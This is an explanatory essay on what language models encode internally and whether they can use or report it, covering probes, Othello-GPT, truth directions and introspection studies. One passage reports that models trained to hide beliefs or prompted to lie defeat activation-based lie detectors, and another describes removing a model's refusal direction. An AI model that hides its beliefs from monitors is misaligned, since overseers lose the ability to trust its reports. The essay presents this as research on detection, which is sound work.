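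A seller who defines understanding as a high test score could truthfully say that a model understands contracts, but buyers would expect more than the score supports. When people are deciding whether to trust a model, it makes sense to say it understands a task only if it also succeeds on unfamiliar cases and uses a mechanism suited to the task. Requiring consciousness would not help, because consciousness might be neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability.

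People also ask whether a model understands because they want to know who deserves credit for its work. We give a student more credit for a proof she understands than for one she has memorised, even if the two look the same on paper. Beckmann and Queloz likewise describe understanding as a cognitive achievement that goes beyond collecting facts. If a model produces a new proof, who deserves credit depends partly on whether the model recombined steps from its training text or found out why the theorem holds. But we usually give credit only to someone who was trying to achieve something. As far as anyone knows, the addition network found a general method without trying to do anything, so it might understand addition on Beckmann and Queloz's account and still deserve no credit.

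Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that there is no definite answer to whether our existing concepts of the mind apply to language models. If so, we might do better to ask which concepts to design. We have no reason to expect a single new concept to serve every purpose. A hospital that wants a model to read patients' notes needs a concept under which confusing the nurse's gender counts as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether switching the model off could harm it needs a concept related to experience or desire.

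## What does a model know internally, and can it use what it knows?

A hospital can test how a model handles a nurse's gender without deciding what "understand" means. Suppose a patient's notes contain the sentence "My brother is a nurse", and a model summarising them calls the nurse *she*. Its activations may still encode that the nurse is a man. It is hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether the model "knows" this, because the word covers several questions, but experiments can separate them. The results in this table are invented.

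| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model encode the nurse's gender? | Apply a probe trained on other texts | The probe classifies the nurse as male |
| Does the encoded gender affect the output? | Change it and compare what the model writes | The French translation changes from *infirmier* to *infirmière*, but the summary still has *she* |
| Can the model use it for many tasks? | Ask for a summary, a translation, and whether the nurse could be somebody's father | Only the pronoun in the summary is wrong |
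| Can the model report it? | Ask whether the nurse is a man or a woman | The model answers correctly |

A model can't use or report a fact that it hasn't encoded in some form. Otherwise, passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. The hospital could use this model to translate the notes but shouldn't use it to summarise them.

### One cause behind many answers

Suppose a model answers *Paris* both when asked where the Eiffel Tower is and when asked which city to visit to see it. It may have memorised the two answers separately, or one internal state may produce both. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that if one state produces both, the model has a kind of "tacit knowledge".

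The account comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and conformity to a rule. A database that contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has explicit knowledge. Conformity requires only that a system's outputs fit the rule, and the same outputs usually fit many rules. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs correctly may conform equally well to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils.

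Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must mean something. A single mechanism, which he called a "causal common factor", must help produce all the answers that depend on the same fact. And all inputs about that fact must share a property that engages the mechanism. Davies thought neural networks lacked such shared properties, because a network's activity for *coffee* differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns of activity needn't be identical, as long as they are similar enough to engage the same mechanism.

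Budding's main evidence is an experiment from 2022 in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in the language model GPT-J. They treated a feedforward network in one of the middle layers as a lookup table. Its input, the "key", identifies a subject, and its output, the "value", contains facts about that subject. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they changed the network's weights so that the tower's key led to a new value. In simplified form, the edit has this effect on any input:

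new output = old output + (new value − old value) × (input · key) / (key · key)

The last fraction is close to 1 for any sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower, however it is worded. It is close to 0 for a subject whose key is nearly at right angles to the tower's. One edit should therefore change every answer about where the tower is without changing answers about the Brandenburg Gate. The edits mostly worked this way, although some did not carry over to paraphrases and some disturbed unrelated facts. In Budding's example, after an edit moves the tower to Berlin, the model generates text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

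The edit acts on GPT-J's representation of the tower, so it could override many answers at once even if the model had stored each one separately. Budding also acknowledges a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that edits to other layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

In the hospital example, the encoded gender may be a common cause of the translation and the answer about fatherhood, but not of the pronoun. On this account, the model has tacit knowledge of the nurse's gender relative to some answers and not others. Some philosophers would not call that knowledge, because a belief is normally available for a much wider range of purposes. Budding leaves that dispute open and uses the term because it helps explain behavior.

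### The board inside Othello-GPT

It is easier to check what a model knows about a board game than what it knows about nurses, because the rules determine the correct state of the board after every move. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules.

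In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square's disc, if any, from the activations. A flexible probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25% in an untrained network. Linear probes were always wrong about at least 20% of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

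*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) soon overturned that conclusion by showing that linear probes work when they are trained to predict whose disc is on a square instead of its colour. Suppose that one number in the activation is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gets 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc gets the reverse. A cutoff at zero perfectly separates "mine" from "theirs", but no cutoff on that number separates black from white. A failed search for a direction may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for different categories from the ones the network uses.

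To find out whether the network uses its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the flexible probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The later layers then predicted moves from the altered activations. The researchers counted an error for each predicted move that was illegal on the altered board and each legal move that was missing. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors with the original activations and 0.12 with the altered ones.

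These figures are for 1,000 boards that can occur in a real game. The researchers also tested 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses what it knows about the board, because it can't have memorised the right moves for impossible boards.

The result also holds in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Without using labelled examples, they matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned very similar board features.

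But Othello-GPT has only one task and no words for describing the board. It encodes the board and uses that information, and we can't compare it with the hospital's model beyond that.

### Is there a direction for truth?

If a direction in a language model's activations separated the statements it represents as true from the rest, researchers could compare what the model writes with what it encodes. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on the activations for statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried to find such a direction without labels, by searching for one that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

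*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that both methods fail to generalise in very basic ways. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may fail on sentences containing *not*. This can happen in a hypothetical model whose first number tracks whether the sentence is true and whose second tracks whether the place names belong together, whatever the sentence says about them.

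| Statement | Truth | Names belong together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For sentences without *not*, the two numbers always agree. A probe trained only on these sentences can classify them all correctly by adding the two numbers, but the sum doesn't separate true from false in negated sentences. If the probe gave more weight to the second number, it would get every negated sentence wrong. Training it on both kinds of sentence would make it use only the first number.

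Marks and Tegmark took roughly this approach. They took simple statements about several subjects, some of them negated, and subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The resulting direction for one subject could separate true from false statements about another, and moving activations along it could make a model treat a false statement as true. This answers much of the complaint about generalisation.

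Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if language models do have beliefs. A direction for popular opinion would pass many of the same tests as a direction for truth, because a statement and its negation can't both be what most people believe, just as they can't both be true. Better sets of statements would help tell the two directions apart only if they included false statements that most people believe.

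In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting an internal state as a representation of belief. The state should be accurate, at least on subjects where the model has had a chance to learn the facts. It should be coherent, so that a model which gives "the nurse is a man" a probability of 90% gives "the nurse is not a man" 10%. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it in producing its output. Marks and Tegmark's experiments bear on accuracy, uniformity and use. The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied in Gemma 3 give reason to doubt uniformity, because a probe kept rating general questions correctly while its ratings of answers about the model itself reversed.

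Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that lie detectors still can't support confident claims about what a model believes. The study tested detectors on 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, every detector did better on more capable models. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief, and checked the belief by reading the reasoning the models wrote before their answers. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning still got 82% right (averaged over lies and honest answers), but partly because the researchers had only included beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

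### Answers that a model can recognise but not produce

A model can also fail to give an answer that its activations seem to favour, with no lying involved. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. They define knowledge of an answer by comparing every correct candidate with every incorrect one:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

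The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its activations. A model has "hidden knowledge" if scores from its activations rank the answers better than any scores from its outputs. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. These were the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Score from a probe |
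|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model writes *BMW* about three times out of four. It does better when asked whether "Volvo Buses" is right. The linear probe ranks both correct answers above all the others.

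Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it never came up. On average, measured knowledge was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 7.2% of the questions, a model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

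Much of this is familiar from human memory, where people can recognise a name they couldn't recall. But the comparison between the probe and the output scores isn't quite even, because only the probe had training on labelled answers, which came from about 2,000 other questions. Some of the gap may come from teaching the probe what the question requires. The researchers tried to limit this by training it on questions the model could already answer, so that it would learn to detect knowledge instead of acquiring it. They tested only three ways of scoring answers from the outputs, although their definition covers every possible way.

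In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. Models could reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference, but training had stored the fact in a form they could retrieve only when starting from A.

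*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that models can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. The seven models tested defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers scored failures to use these concepts from 0, for none, to 1, for performance no better than chance. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average score was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for producing them.

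We can't assume these percentages hold for the models of 2026. GPT-4 is more than three years old, Gekhman and colleagues' largest model had nine billion parameters, and current systems usually reason at length before they answer, which gives them more chances to recall a name or notice a failed rhyme. The studies are still useful examples of how a model can succeed at recognition, recall or application while failing at another of the three.

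### Which internal states can a model report?

More recent evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked inside several of Anthropic's Claude models for the states that a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction in a layer along which a small change would, on average over 1,000 varied prompts, do most to make the model say that word then or later. In symbols, the score of a word is

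score = word's output vector · (J × activation)

where J is a table of numbers that describes the average effect of changes at that layer on the last one. The averaging matters because it favours directions that help the model say *spider* whenever spiders become relevant, not just in one sentence. Typically about 25 of these word directions are noticeably active at once, and together they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

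The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the *Soccer* direction was active, and swapping it for *Rugby* made the model answer "Rugby". The method picks directions for their effect on words, which partly guarantees this result. A better test used concept vectors computed in a different way. Only 6–7% of such a vector's variation lay in the word directions, but swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped everything else.

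The same directions also represent intermediate steps that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and *spider* is active in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped *spider* for *ant*, it answered 6. Swaps like this made the expected answer the model's top prediction in 70% of 50 prompts. Swapping *France* for *China* made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across all the functions the researchers tested, however, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. Small numbers were particularly hard to swap.

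The experiment most relevant to the male nurse example uses passages that don't name the language they're written in. The researchers swapped the direction for *Spanish* with the one for *French* and gave the model different tasks.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
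| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence in the Spanish text | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for all eight passages. The model evidently has some other record of the language, which it uses to write Spanish and to notice the French sentence. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right width while no number was active among the word directions. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers became active, and swapping them changed the answer but not the line breaks.

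A correct report is therefore weak evidence about what produced a model's other behavior. If choosing a pronoun is as automatic as continuing a Spanish text, the hospital's model could use one record to answer a question about the nurse and another to write *she*. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test pronouns, so this is only a possibility, but researchers could test it by swapping *male* and *female* in the same way.

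The researchers call these reportable states a "global workspace", after a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain. They are comparing what the states do, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that the study changed partly in response to their queries. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication. The method also misses concepts that take more than one word piece to write, so a fact may be reportable without the method detecting it.

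### Can a model notice a planted concept?

A model's report about its internal state may be correct by luck or because the model infers it from the conversation. To rule this out, researchers plant a concept that the conversation doesn't mention. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they added vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, to the activations of open models. They told the model that they might do this and asked whether it detected "an injected thought".

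Naming the concept is less interesting than detecting the vector, because a vector for bread makes the word *bread* more likely anyway. To detect vectors, the model has to answer "yes" when there is one and "no" when there isn't. At a moderate strength, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected only 10.8% of the vectors, but it never answered "yes" when there was none. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the model answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was a vector, so it wasn't detecting them.

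The ability appeared during training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not during training on good answers alone. The researchers traced it to components that respond to unusual activations in many different directions. These switch off other components that make the model answer "no" by default. A mostly separate set of components, in later layers, supplies the concept's name. A model may therefore detect a change without being able to identify it, or be able to name the concept but still answer "no".

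Gemma can detect more than its default "no" suggests. Chatbots learn to refuse some requests, and a single direction has a large influence on those refusals. Removing that direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers also trained a single vector that could be added regardless of which concept was planted. It raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in its training, without a meaningful increase in false alarms.

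### Missing knowledge or poor access?

A model that uses a fact for some tasks but not others can be said to know the fact without always being able to access it. The added vector is good evidence that this happens with planted concepts. A single vector can't contain a separate answer for each concept, so the information must already have been in the model. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with arithmetic. When they suppressed the most active word directions, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on mathematical problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. Writing gave it another way to keep results that it could no longer store internally.

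One can also say that knowing a fact means being able to use it, so a model that can't use a fact doesn't know it. People who agree with Ryle about understanding will find this natural. This view also keeps us from attributing knowledge too freely. If a model's activations preserve the digits of two long numbers, a powerful enough probe could multiply them, but it would be silly to say that the model already knew the product. The reversal curse shows that something can be missing even when the fact is present in some form. A model that learned the name of Tom Cruise's mother from sentences about him might have no stored connection from her name to his.

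Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which of a model's many mechanisms handles a given task. A shortcut from *nurse* to *she* could determine the pronoun in the summary, while a better mechanism connects *brother* to *infirmier* in the translation. Such a model isn't well described as either knowing or not knowing that the nurse is a man.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to see how much new information it takes to fix the error. If the instruction "check every pronoun" or a vector trained only on sentences about plumbers and teachers is enough to make the hospital's model write *he*, the model already had the information it needed but failed to access it. If only training on sentences about male nurses works, the model may have encoded the nurse's gender all along, but it probably lacked the connection from that gender to the pronoun.
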